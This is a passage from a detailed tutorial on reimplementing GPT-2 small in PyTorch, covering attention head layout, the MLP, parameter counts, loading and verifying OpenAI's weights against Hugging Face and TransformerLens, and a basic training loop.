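then token 2's masked result turns into $(2 \times 0.804 + 1 \times 0.196,\ 1 \times 0.196) \approx (1.80,\ 0.20)$, and this is what the head adds to the residual stream at that position. In GPT-2 the same step turns 64 numbers into 768.

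These numbers make a decent test for real code, because each likely mistake gives a different answer for token 2. Forgetting to divide by the square root gives masked weights of 0.881 and 0.119. Swapping queries and keys gives 0.670 and 0.330. Applying the mask after softmax leaves 0.446 and 0.108, which add up to only 0.554.

Queries and keys are easy to swap by mistake. An intermediate snippet in *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* multiplies the input by `w_k` to get the queries and by `w_q` to get the keys, though the post's final version gets them right. The swap would only affect the names in a model trained from random weights, but it transposes the matrix of attention scores in a model that uses OpenAI's weights.

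### Separate heads or one large matrix

OpenAI's published weights don't come as 12 separate sets of matrices. Each layer has one matrix of shape [768, 2304] for all the queries, keys and values, since $2304 = 3 \times 12 \times 64$. Code for this fused layout multiplies once and then cuts the result up:

```python
qkv = x @ W_qkv + b_qkv                    # [2, 6, 2304]
q, k, v = qkv.split(768, dim=-1)           # three of [2, 6, 768]
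q = q.view(2, 6, 12, 64).transpose(1, 2)   # [2, 12, 6, 64]
k = k.view(2, 6, 12, 64).transpose(1, 2)
v = v.view(2, 6, 12, 64).transpose(1, 2)
```

The two layouts compute the same thing. In a matrix multiplication, each column of the weight matrix produces its own column of the output, so placing 36 matrices of 64 columns side by side, multiplying once and splitting the output every 64 columns gives the same result as 36 separate multiplications. If the heads are numbered from 0, head $h$ has its query weights in the 64 columns starting at $64h$, its key weights 768 columns later, and its value weights another 768 after that. The output weights are stacked by rows in the same way, so head $h$'s $W_O$ is 64 consecutive rows of a single [768, 768] matrix.

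The fused layout is faster on a graphics card, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic. One GPT-2 head needs about 1.2 million multiplications for 6 tokens with either layout, according to the formula in Made of Bugs.

The fused code is harder to read, and one line in it is easy to get wrong. The code must reshape the data to [2, 6, 12, 64] before the transpose. Reshaping directly to [2, 12, 6, 64] gives a tensor of the right shape but mixes up the values from different tokens and heads.

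*Building GPT-2 From Scratch* keeps the matrices separate for interpretability. It stacks the heads along an extra axis instead of looping over them, so the loss of speed probably doesn't matter much on a model this small.

CS336 asks students to use one matrix multiplication each for queries, keys and values, with fusing the three as an extra challenge. A learner who has the separate version working can fuse them in about ten minutes, then give both versions the same weights and compare their outputs. Converting OpenAI's weights to the separate layout takes a few lines of reshaping when loading them.

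### The MLP

The MLP takes each position's vector, expands it to 3,072 numbers, applies a curved function called GELU to each number, and shrinks the result back to 768:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(x W_{in} + b_{in})\, W_{out} + b_{out}$$

```python
def mlp(x, W_in, b_in, W_out, b_out):
    h = x @ W_in + b_in                                    # [2, 6, 3072]
    h = torch.nn.functional.gelu(h, approximate="tanh")    # [2, 6, 3072]
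    return h @ W_out + b_out                               # [2, 6, 768]
```

GELU makes the expansion useful. Without it, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one multiplication by a [768, 768] matrix, and the extra width would add nothing.

Made of Bugs describes an MLP layer as a list of independent neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each layer. Each neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its column of $W_{in}$, applies the activation function to that number, multiplies its row of $W_{out}$ by the result, and adds the scaled row to the layer's output. Each neuron is simple, and all of the layer's complexity comes from adding up so many of them.

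GPT-2 uses an approximation to GELU:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) \approx 0.5\,x\left(1 + \tanh\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\left(x + 0.044715\,x^3\right)\right)\right)$$

PyTorch's GELU defaults to the exact function, so the code has to set `approximate="tanh"` to match GPT-2. The two versions are very close: at $x = 1$, the approximation gives 0.84119 and the exact function gives 0.84134. Using the wrong one is among the hardest mistakes to find later, since the model still produces good English.

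*Building GPT-2 From Scratch* has this mistake, and nothing in the post would reveal it. The line that should test the MLP runs the attention class a second time instead. At the end, the author generates 100 tokens with the handwritten model and then 100 with a trusted copy, and the two printed texts look the same. This doesn't compare the two models, because the trusted copy continues the handwritten model's text instead of starting from the original prompt.

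Two quick checks would have helped. One is to compare the activation function's output at $x = 1$ with the value above, to five decimals. The other is to run the MLP on the full [2, 6, 768] grid and then on a single vector from it. The outputs for that vector should match, because the MLP treats every position separately. *GPT-2 from scratch with torch* (Keydana, 2023), a version in R, gives this as the reason the layer is called "position-wise".

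### The block

A block is one attention layer and one MLP layer, each with a LayerNorm in front. GPT-2 small has 12 of them. Each block makes two additions to the residual stream:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x))$$

```python
def block(x, p):                                       # p holds this block's weights
    x = x + attention(layer_norm(x, *p.ln1), *p.attn)  # [2, 6, 768]
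    x = x + mlp(layer_norm(x, *p.ln2), *p.mlp)         # [2, 6, 768]
    return x
```

The MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it, so the order of the two lines matters.

One difference between GPT-2 and its predecessors is the position of LayerNorm. The 2017 transformer applied it after the addition, as $\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$, and so rescaled the whole stream twice in every block. GPT-2 rescales only the copy that goes into each layer, so only additions change the stream itself. According to CS336, researchers have found that this makes training more stable, and the usual intuition is that gradients flow more easily through a stream that no layer rescales. GPT-2's placement also lets interpretability researchers treat the stream as a sum of the layers' contributions.

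Diagrams are a common source of error here. Keydana reproduces the diagram from the first GPT paper and says it is still valid for GPT-2, but that diagram puts LayerNorm after attention and after the MLP. Keydana's code correctly puts it before each of them. When a diagram and a program conflict, a learner should follow the program.

Setting $W_O$, $W_{out}$ and their biases to zero tests where the code applies LayerNorm. The attention and MLP layers then output zero, so the block should return its input exactly. If LayerNorm is in the older position, after the residual addition, the block will return a rescaled vector instead.

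Some versions, including Keydana's, also contain dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. Dropout has no weights, and it must be off whenever the learner compares outputs. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` turns it off.

### Final LayerNorm and unembedding

After the twelfth block, the model applies one more LayerNorm, which the first GPT didn't have, and then turns each vector into 50,257 logits. This final LayerNorm is necessary because nothing has rescaled the residual stream, and after 24 additions its values can be large.

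```python
def gpt2(tokens):
    x = W_E[tokens] + W_pos[:tokens.shape[1]]   # [2, 6, 768]
    for p in blocks:
        x = block(x, p)                         # [2, 6, 768]
    x = layer_norm(x, g_final, b_final)         # [2, 6, 768]
    return x @ W_E.T                            # [2, 6, 50257]
```

The last line computes the logits with the transpose of the token table $W_E$, a reuse called weight tying. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row of $W_E$, with no bias added. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* gives two reasons for weight tying: it saves parameters, and a matrix that maps both from and to words may in theory learn a richer representation.

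When a model uses PyTorch's ready-made layers, tying the unembedding to the token embedding takes one extra line, as in *gpt2-stinfo / model.py*, a copy of Karpathy's nanoGPT code. PyTorch's linear layer stores its weights with the output dimension first, so the unembedding has the same [50257, 768] shape as the token embedding and the two can share one tensor without a transpose.

The best test of the whole model needs no trained weights. It runs the model on 6 tokens, then on the first 3 alone, and compares the logits for those three positions. They should agree apart from rounding error, since no position may depend on later tokens. CS336 mentions running the model separately on every prefix as the naive alternative to a mask, and this test compares the two methods. It catches any leak from later tokens, anywhere in the model. It does not catch a wrong GELU or a missing division by 8,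 because those errors produce the same wrong logits in both runs.

### Counting the parameters

Counting the parameters is another useful check. For GPT-2 small, `sum(p.numel() for p in model.parameters())` should return 124,439,808.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position table | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| *In each block:* | | |
| First LayerNorm | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
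| Queries, keys, values | 768 × 2,304 + 2,304 | 1,771,776 |
| Attention output | 768 × 768 + 768 | 590,592 |
| Second LayerNorm | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| MLP, first half | 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 | 2,362,368 |
| MLP, second half | 3,072 × 768 + 768 | 2,360,064 |
| *One block* | | 7,087,872 |
| *Twelve blocks* | | 85,054,464 |
| Final LayerNorm | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Unembedding | shared with the token table | 0 |
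| **Total** | | **124,439,808** |

*Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2* gets the same total from the same sum, and *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an interactive page, shows how the total changes with the model's dimensions. The MLPs hold 56.7 million parameters, twice the attention layers' 28.3 million. The token table accounts for 31% of the model.

The layout of the heads doesn't affect the parameter count. Twelve heads, each with three 768 × 64 matrices and three biases of length 64, also have 1,771,776 parameters in total.

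Biases, apart from the shifts inside LayerNorm, account for 82,944 parameters, or 0.07% of the total. Most recent models leave them out, and so does CS336. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32g* (2026) says that biases on queries, keys and values are no longer common, though they seemed to help in its author's own model. A copy of GPT-2 needs biases because OpenAI's weights include them.

A learner who forgets the key bias will still match GPT-2's outputs, but their parameter count will be 9,216 too low. The bias adds the same amount, $q_i \cdot b_K$, to every attention score in a row, and adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change its softmax.

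The most common wrong total is probably 163,037,184. This is what a model gets if its unembedding is a separate matrix, because the code then counts another 38,597,376 parameters:

$$124{,}439{,}808 + 38{,}597{,}376 = 163{,}037{,}184$$

Such a model can still be a faithful copy of GPT-2 as long as both matrices hold the same numbers, but they will diverge if the learner trains it. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* deliberately uses this untied design and gives the unembedding a bias of 50,257 zeros that training never changes. PyTorch counts those zeros too, so the line above would give 163,087,441 for that model. A tied model can also produce the larger total if the learner adds up the entries of its state dict (PyTorch's table of weights by name) instead of its parameters, because the shared matrix appears there under both names.

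The page for *chris gpt 2 124m*, an independent reproduction of GPT-2, gives another close count, 124,475,904 parameters. Its token table has 50,304 rows instead of 50,257, and the 47 extra rows of 768 numbers account for the difference of 36,096. The number 50,304 is a multiple of 128, which suits graphics cards better. The tokenizer never produces the extra tokens, so the rows do no harm in a newly trained model, but OpenAI's table needs padding to fit this model.

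## Loading the GPT-2 weights and checking the copy

Random weights are enough to check that the code runs and that no position uses later tokens, but checking that it computes what GPT-2 computes requires OpenAI's weights. Training fitted the matrices in the sixth block, for example, to the vectors that the first five blocks produced with GPT-2's own LayerNorm, scaling and activation function. If the handwritten code gets one of those operations badly wrong, the later matrices receive vectors unlike any from training, and the predictions become much worse.

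A learner's page, *GPT-2*, describes loading OpenAI's weights as "direct verification that the architecture is correct". This is slightly too strong, because a small enough mistake hardly changes the predictions. The strength of the check depends on what the learner compares after loading the weights.

### Converting the Hugging Face checkpoint

Hugging Face hosts OpenAI's weights in a form PyTorch can read. The first step is to list their names and shapes:

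```python
import torch
from types import SimpleNamespace
from einops import rearrange
from transformers import GPT2LMHeadModel

hf = GPT2LMHeadModel.from_pretrained(
    "openai-community/gpt2", attn_implementation="eager").float().eval()
sd = {name: w.clone() for name, w in hf.state_dict().items()}
for name, w in sd.items():
    print(name, tuple(w.shape))
```

The `clone` matters because a state dict shares memory with its model. Without it, a learner who edits a weight in the copy may also change the reference, so the two will still match.

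In current versions of the library the list has 149 entries, 12 for each block and 5 others. All the names except the last in this table begin with `transformer.`, and `i` is the block's number, from 0 to 11:

| Name | Shape | Place in the handwritten model | Transpose for PyTorch's linear layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `wte.weight` | [50257, 768] | Token table | No |
| `wpe.weight` | [1024, 768] | Position table | No |
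| `h.i.ln_1.weight`, `.bias` | [768] each | Scale and shift before attention | No |
| `h.i.attn.c_attn.weight` | [768, 2304] | Queries, keys and values | Yes |
| `h.i.attn.c_attn.bias` | [2304] | Their biases | No |
| `h.i.attn.c_proj.weight` | [768, 768] | Attention output | Yes |
| `h.i.attn.c_proj.bias` | [768] | Its bias | No |
| `h.i.ln_2.weight`, `.bias` | [768] each | Scale and shift before the MLP | No |
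| `h.i.mlp.c_fc.weight` | [768, 3072] | First half of the MLP | Yes |
| `h.i.mlp.c_fc.bias` | [3072] | Its bias | No |
| `h.i.mlp.c_proj.weight` | [3072, 768] | Second half of the MLP | Yes |
| `h.i.mlp.c_proj.bias` | [768] | Its bias | No |
| `ln_f.weight`, `.bias` | [768] each | Final scale and shift | No |
| `lm_head.weight` | [50257, 768] | Unembedding, same tensor as the token table | No |

The transposes are necessary because Hugging Face's GPT-2 uses a layer called Conv1D for these four matrices, and Conv1D stores the input dimension first, unlike PyTorch's linear layer. Despite its name, Conv1D performs no convolution. A short script in j3m's *Some clarification on Conv1D* shows that it gives the same output as PyTorch's linear function with the weights transposed.

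Whether to transpose therefore depends on the learner's code. A model built from `nn.Linear` needs all four transposes in each block, 48 in total. Code that multiplies by hand, as in `x @ W_in`, needs none because its weight matrices already have the input dimension first. Copying a tutorial's transposes into such code would put the weights in the wrong orientation.

For code with separate heads, the remaining work is to cut up the fused matrix. This loader fills the variables that the handwritten forward pass uses:

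```python
def load_block(i):
    take = lambda name: sd.pop(f"transformer.h.{i}.{name}")
    by_head = lambda W: rearrange(W, "m (h d) -> h m d", h=12)    # [12, 768, 64]
    bias = lambda b: rearrange(b, "(h d) -> h d", h=12)           # [12, 64]

    W_Q, W_K, W_V = take("attn.c_attn.weight").split(768, dim=1)  # three of [768, 768]
    b_Q, b_K, b_V = take("attn.c_attn.bias").split(768)           # three of [768]
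    W_O = rearrange(take("attn.c_proj.weight"),
                    "(h d) m -> h d m", h=12)                     # [12, 64, 768]
    return SimpleNamespace(
        ln1=(take("ln_1.weight"), take("ln_1.bias")),
        attn=(by_head(W_Q), bias(b_Q), by_head(W_K), bias(b_K),
              by_head(W_V), bias(b_V), W_O, take("attn.c_proj.bias")),
        ln2=(take("ln_2.weight"), take("ln_2.bias")),
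        mlp=(take("mlp.c_fc.weight"), take("mlp.c_fc.bias"),
             take("mlp.c_proj.weight"), take("mlp.c_proj.bias")))

W_E, W_pos = sd.pop("transformer.wte.weight"), sd.pop("transformer.wpe.weight")
blocks = [load_block(i) for i in range(12)]
g_final, b_final = sd.pop("transformer.ln_f.weight"), sd.pop("transformer.ln_f.bias")
print(list(sd))                                                   # ['lm_head.weight']
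```

`pop` removes each entry as the code reads it, so reading the same entry twice raises an error, and any entry the learner forgot is still there at the end. Only `lm_head.weight` should remain, because the handwritten model doesn't need it. A learner who has a separate unembedding layer should tie it to the token table, as Hugging Face does by default.

#### Stored masks and alarming messages

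OpenAI's weights don't include a causal mask, but the file on Hugging Face does. Each block has a 1,024 by 1,024 grid named `attn.bias`, and some versions of the library also have `attn.masked_bias`, the large negative number used for the masked scores. Modular's *Weight adaptation* skips both because neither is a trainable parameter. Current versions of the library leave them out of the state dict, so most learners see them only if they open the file directly. Counting every number in the file gives 137,022,720 instead of 124,439,808, because the twelve masks hold 12,582,912.

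A filter that skips the mask buffers by matching names that end in `attn.bias` also skips `attn.c_attn.bias`, the real bias for queries, keys and values. Matching `.attn.bias`, with a leading dot, avoids this.

Messages about these buffers can look more serious than they are. In the forum thread *GPT2LMHeadModel.from_pretrained('gpt2') not loading attn weights*, a user got a warning that `h.0.attn.masked_bias` and its counterparts in other layers were "newly initialized", which sounds as if the attention weights were missing. In *for pytorch weight file*, the same names caused a loading error, which the user traced to the library version. A change to Hugging Face's code, *Avoid unnecessary warnings when loading pretrained model*, later put `masked_bias` and `lm_head.weight` on a list of names that a GPT-2 file may lack, but a message that lists any other name is worth investigating.

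### Copying from TransformerLens

TransformerLens, a mechanistic interpretability library that Nanda created, stores attention weights by head, so the learner doesn't have to split the fused matrix. In each layer, $W_Q$ has the shape [12, 768, 64]. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, Nanda's minimal GPT-2 has the same internal structure and activation names as HookedTransformer, the library's older model class. A learner who keeps those names can load all the weights with one line of code.

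HookedTransformer changes the weights as it loads them, to make the model easier to analyse. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documents four changes that are on by default.

Folding LayerNorm moves its learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ into the next matrix. If $\hat{x}$ is the vector after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$(\hat{x} \odot \gamma + \beta)\,W + b = \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big) + (\beta W + b)$$

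The right-hand side is an ordinary linear layer with new weights and a new bias, so LayerNorm no longer needs parameters of its own.

Centring the writing weights subtracts the mean from every vector that the embeddings, attention layers and MLPs add to the residual stream. This changes the residual stream but not the logits, because each LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input anyway.

Centring the unembedding shifts the logits at each position so that they average zero, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and -2.

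Folding the value biases uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Every position therefore receives a head's whole value bias whatever the head attends to, and the library can move it into the layer's output bias:

$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_{h=1}^{12} b_V^h W_O^h$$

These changes don't affect the model's predictions, but the resulting weights no longer fit a plain copy of GPT-2. The final LayerNorm's shift becomes an unembedding bias, which GPT-2 doesn't have, and the unembedding is no longer the transpose of the token table, so a model with tied weights can't hold the result. An untied model with an unembedding bias can, if its LayerNorms keep their initial scale of 1 and shift of 0. If the learner then loads the LayerNorm weights from Hugging Face, the model applies every scale twice.

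The simplest solution is to call `from_pretrained_no_processing`, which turns all the changes off. LP's notebook *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes*, based on ARENA's code, turns off three of them individually and leaves the value biases folded. Its copy then agreed with the reference on the most likely next token all 20 times, and the largest difference between their logits was 0.000107. The match is close, but code that never added the value biases would also pass this test, because all 9,216 of them arrive as zeros.

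Newer versions of the library avoid the problem. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced version 3.0 in April. Since that version, the recommended class has been TransformerBridge, which wraps Hugging Face's own model and leaves the weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. HookedTransformer still works, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version. The TransformerLens migration guide lists per-head attributes such as `W_Q` as unchanged but doesn't list the state dict, so copying the attributes one by one is safer than relying on the single line in an old tutorial.

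The library also puts GPT-2's end-of-text token, number 50256, in front of any text it receives as a string, but Hugging Face's tokenizer doesn't. The learner should therefore give both models the same token IDs. If one model gets the string and the other gets Hugging Face's tokens, they process different sequences and a correct copy seems to fail.

Hugging Face is the better of the two routes for a first attempt. Converting its weights is a useful way to learn how GPT-2 lays out its attention heads, and the reference for checking the copy is the implementation that most other people use. HookedTransformer is a rewrite of each model, and Larson calls any divergence from Hugging Face's version "a latent source of bugs".

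### Which mistakes stop the program

PyTorch raises an error when loading a tensor of the wrong shape. If a learner who uses `nn.Linear` forgets to transpose the fused attention matrix, its shape is [768, 2304] instead of [2304, 768], so it fails to load. Both MLP matrices fail in the same way. The attention output matrix is square, so it loads without an error in either orientation.

The small attention example in the previous section shows what happens next. There, token 2's masked result was (0.804, 0.196), and multiplying by the output matrix gave (1.80, 0.20). With the matrix transposed, the same step gives

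$$(0.804,\ 0.196)\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx (1.61,\ 1.00)$$

This is a vector of the right length with the wrong contents, and in GPT-2 it happens in all twelve layers.

*Loading Pretrained Weights & Transfer Learning*, a draft lesson, gives common advice that causes this bug. It recommends transposing a matrix if its shape doesn't match, which fixes three of the four matrices but skips the square one. Because the shape errors go away, the learner has good reason to think the problem is solved. It is safer to list the four matrices by name and transpose all of them.

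Many other mistakes also leave the shapes correct. Each block has six vectors of length 768 (two scales, two shifts and two output biases), and any two can be swapped without changing a shape. The same is true of the query, key and value slices of the fused matrix. Replacing `(h d)` with `(d h)` in the loader gives each head 64 columns scattered across the matrix, but the result still has the right shape.

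PyTorch's `strict=False` option causes trouble of its own. LP uses it because the reference's state dict contains entries that the copy lacks. But it also makes PyTorch ignore misspelt names, and a layer with a misspelt name keeps its random weights. The call returns the names it couldn't match, so the learner should print them:

```python
result = model.load_state_dict(weights, strict=False)
print(result.missing_keys, result.unexpected_keys)
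```

The first list should contain nothing but buffers such as masks, and perhaps a tied unembedding.

### Checks, from weakest to strongest

Comparing names, shapes and the parameter count takes a minute and catches missing layers, but it doesn't test how the code uses the weights. Comparing every weight with the reference's isn't enough either. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (2025) describes two copies of one model that had identical weights but gave different logits, and tentatively attributes the difference to the matrix operations.

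Running the loaded model on random tokens is a weak check. The output should have shape [2, 6, 50257] and contain no NaNs, but a model with almost any of the silent mistakes above would also pass.

#### Sampled text

A model with large errors, such as transposed output matrices or layers with random weights, should generate gibberish. Many smaller mistakes would still leave the text fluent, because generation only uses the order and rough size of the logits.

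Using the wrong version of GELU will rarely change which token has the highest logit, because the outputs of the two versions never differ by more than about 0.0005.

A mistake in the LayerNorm constant $\epsilon$ is even harder to notice. Leaving $\epsilon$ out changes the result by 0.0005% for a vector with variance 1 and by 0.025% for a vector with variance 0.02, so the omission matters most where the residual stream is small.

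GPT-2 small often repeats itself when it always picks the most likely token, so repetitive text is also not a sign of a bug. LP's copy, run this way, followed a sentence about enjoying the tutorial with two more that began "I hope you enjoyed reading".

#### Loss on a known text

The loss is the average of minus the natural log of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token:

```python
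logp = gpt2(tokens)[:, :-1].log_softmax(-1)
loss = -logp.gather(-1, tokens[:, 1:, None]).mean()
```

A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.82$. *Loading Pretrained Weights & Transfer Learning* suggests that GPT-2 should have a loss of about 3 to 4 on English text, and that a loss over 10 means something is wrong.

That range is too wide to be a good test. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* computes GPT-2 small's loss on the first sentence of the GPT-2 paper's abstract and gets 3.999. When it sets the values of one attention head in the first layer to zero, the loss rises only to 4.117. So someone who checks only that the loss is about 4 could miss a head that doesn't work at all.

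The exact loss is a far more useful check. To reproduce it, the learner removes the hyphen from "task-specific" in that sentence and puts the end-of-text token at the start, which makes 33 tokens. The loss should be 3.999 to three decimals. This check can still miss errors that cancel out in the average, and it can't detect a constant added to every logit.

#### Each component against the reference

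Comparing the two models stage by stage is the best way to find an error, though it takes more code than the other checks. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends 32-bit numbers and "eager" attention in both models, so the loading code above selects eager attention. Hugging Face's own GPT-2 example uses a faster attention routine that rounds differently.

Hugging Face's model can return the residual stream after each block:

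```python
with torch.no_grad():
    ref = hf(tokens, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
    x = W_E[tokens] + W_pos[:tokens.shape[1]]
    print("embeddings", (x - ref[0]).abs().max())
    for i in range(11):
        x = block(x, blocks[i])
        print(i, (x - ref[i + 1]).abs().max())
    x = layer_norm(block(x, blocks[11]), g_final, b_final)
    print("final", (x - ref[12]).abs().max())
```

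The mistake is at or before the first stage where the numbers clearly disagree. The loop stops after eleven blocks because Hugging Face applies the final LayerNorm before it stores the last entry, so the twelfth block's raw output won't match that entry even if the copy is correct.

How much a small difference between the copy's activations and the original's matters depends on the size of the entry. At the first position, a few entries of GPT-2's residual stream can run into the thousands, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.0002 apart, so rounding alone can produce a difference that large.

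TransformerLens' guide suggests starting with a single token, then trying 5 to 10, then more. For GPT-2, this helps narrow down the cause of a mismatch. With one token, softmax receives only one score, so the attention weight is 1 regardless of the queries and keys. The result depends on the values, the output matrix, LayerNorm and the MLP. If the outputs match for one token but not for six, the error is probably in the queries, the keys, the scaling, the mask or the position table.

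Within a block, a forward hook can save what each part of the reference produces. A hook is a function that PyTorch runs whenever a given layer finishes:

```python
saved = {}
def save(name):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        saved[name] = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    return hook

hf.transformer.h[0].ln_1.register_forward_hook(save("ln1"))
hf.transformer.h[0].attn.register_forward_hook(save("attn"))
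hf.transformer.h[0].mlp.register_forward_hook(save("mlp"))
```

After the next run of `hf`, the learner can compare each saved tensor with the same tensor from their own model. If the queries, keys and values all match but the attention output doesn't, the first thing to check, according to the guide, is whether the heads were reshaped correctly. Checking parts in isolation misses mistakes in how they fit together, such as giving the MLP the residual stream from before attention instead of after it.

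#### Full logits

The strongest check compares all 50,257 logits at every position:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    print((gpt2(tokens) - hf(tokens).logits).abs().max())
```

The result is never exactly zero, because computers round, and two programs that add the same numbers in a different order round differently. TransformerLens' guide gives these rules of thumb for the largest difference:

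| Setting | Ordinary rounding |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, eager attention | Under 0.00005; 0.0001 or more is suspicious |
| 32-bit, PyTorch's fast attention | Under 0.0005 |
| bfloat16 (a 16-bit format), eager attention | Under 0.01 |

These figures come from TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's own layers, so a handwritten model may well differ slightly more. LP's 0.000107 is just over the threshold but probably harmless.

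To tell rounding error from a bug, the guide recommends repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers on both sides. Rounding errors should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, so 0.0001 becomes roughly 0.000000000001. If the difference stays about the same, it comes from a bug. The learner calls `hf.double()`, builds `sd` again and reruns the loader. This test exposes a wrong GELU or a wrong $\epsilon$, since neither error comes from rounding.

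Printing the largest difference is better than relying on `torch.allclose`. By default, `torch.allclose` allows an error proportional to each number, which comes to about 0.001 for a logit of -100 and almost nothing for one near zero.

Matching logits show only that the copy works on the inputs the learner tried. A six-token text uses only six rows of the position table, and a single text can't show whether the code mixes up texts in a batch. Matching logits also don't prove that the weights are the same, since a copy without the key biases produces the same logits. The comparison also doesn't test the code used only in training.

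### Symptoms and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Shape error for `c_attn`, `c_fc` or the MLP's `c_proj` | Missing transpose for `nn.Linear` | Transpose all four matrices by name, including the square one |
| Message about missing `masked_bias` or `lm_head.weight` only | Stored mask or tied unembedding | Confirm that the unembedding shares the token table |
| No error, but loss near 10 or above | Layers still random after `strict=False`, or a tokenizer with different numbering | Print the unmatched names; compare token numbers |
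| No error, but gibberish, even though all names match | Square matrix in the wrong orientation, or heads cut up wrongly | Compare the first block on one token |
| One token matches, six don't | Queries and keys swapped, wrong scaling, mask or positions | Compare embeddings, then attention weights in the first block |
| Only the last block seems wrong | Reference includes the final LayerNorm | Apply it to the copy before comparing |
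| Every logit at a position is off by the same amount | Centred unembedding in TransformerLens | Reload without processing, or compare log-probabilities |
| Predictions seem unrelated to the reference's, though each model writes well | Extra end-of-text token in one input | Give both models the same integers |
| Difference changes from run to run | Dropout | Call `eval()` on both models |
| Good text, but the logit difference survives 64-bit numbers | Wrong GELU, $\epsilon$ or variance | Test LayerNorm and the MLP separately |

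### When the copy is done

The copy is done when the loader has used every weight exactly once, apart from the tied unembedding, and the largest logit difference is about 0.0001 or less in 32-bit precision and almost zero in 64-bit. The logits should match this closely for a single token, a batch of two different texts, and one text of the full 1,024 tokens. The loss on the GPT-2 abstract should also be 3.999.

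The comparison is worth saving as a small test file, which can be rerun in a few seconds after each change to the model, such as fusing the heads.

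## Training a small model and experimenting on it

Matching OpenAI's logits shows that the forward pass is right, but it doesn't test the training code. In the last part of the exercise, the learner writes that code and uses it to train a small model. The same program produces different weights when its random numbers change, so there are no exact reference weights to check against. The learner has to judge the result from measurements, and interpreting them correctly takes some practice.

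### The training loop

The training data is one very long row of token numbers. CS336 follows the usual practice of joining all the documents end to end, with the end-of-text token between them. A batch is a set of windows cut from random places in that row. Each window supplies both the inputs and the targets, because the target at every position is just the next token:

| Input | So | long | and | thanks | for |
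|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | long | and | thanks | for | all |

In the code below, `model` is the handwritten GPT-2 inside a PyTorch module that registers its weights as parameters. The token file uses 16-bit integers, which are large enough for the vocabulary's 50,257 token IDs, and `np.memmap` reads windows from disk as needed.

```python
import math, numpy as np, torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

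train = np.memmap("train.bin", dtype=np.uint16, mode="r")

def get_batch(data, B=32, m=256):
    starts = np.random.randint(0, len(data) - m, size=B)
    rows = np.stack([data[i:i + m + 1] for i in starts]).astype(np.int64)
    rows = torch.from_numpy(rows)                  # [32, 257]
    return rows[:, :-1], rows[:, 1:]               # two of [32, 256]

def lr_at(t, peak=6e-4, low=6e-5, warm=100, end=5000):
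    if t < warm:
        return peak * (t + 1) / warm
    return low + 0.5 * (peak - low) * (1 + math.cos(math.pi * (t - warm) / (end - warm)))

opt = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters(), betas=(0.9, 0.95), weight_decay=0.1)
for step in range(5000):
    for group in opt.param_groups:
        group["lr"] = lr_at(step)
    x, y = get_batch(train)
    logits = model(x)                              # [32, 256, 50257]
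    loss = F.cross_entropy(logits.flatten(0, 1), y.flatten())
    opt.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_(model.parameters(), 1.0)
    opt.step()
```

The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, averaged over all 8,192 positions in the batch. For one position with logits $z$ and true next token $t$, it is

$$\ell = -z_t + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - [i = t]$$

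where $[i = t]$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for the others. If the model gives " all" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the gradient for its logit is -0.75. The gradients for all the other logits are positive and add up to 0.75. Moving against the gradient therefore raises " all" and lowers every other token in proportion to its probability. `loss.backward()` applies the chain rule to work out what this implies for every weight in the model. PyTorch adds new gradients to any old ones, so the loop clears them first.

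AdamW, the optimizer in most current training code, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient squared:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\lambda\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $t$ the step number, starting at 1. On the first step the fractions cancel to 1 or -1, so every weight moves by about $\alpha$, whatever the size of its gradient. Later, a weight still moves by about $\alpha$ per step if its gradient keeps the same sign, but hardly moves if the sign keeps flipping. The term $\alpha\lambda\theta$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

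The learning rate climbs from near zero over a short warm-up, then falls along half a cosine wave. CS336 suggests making it reach its minimum exactly at the last step. Gradient clipping limits the damage from unusual batches by scaling the whole gradient vector down to length 1 if it is longer than that.

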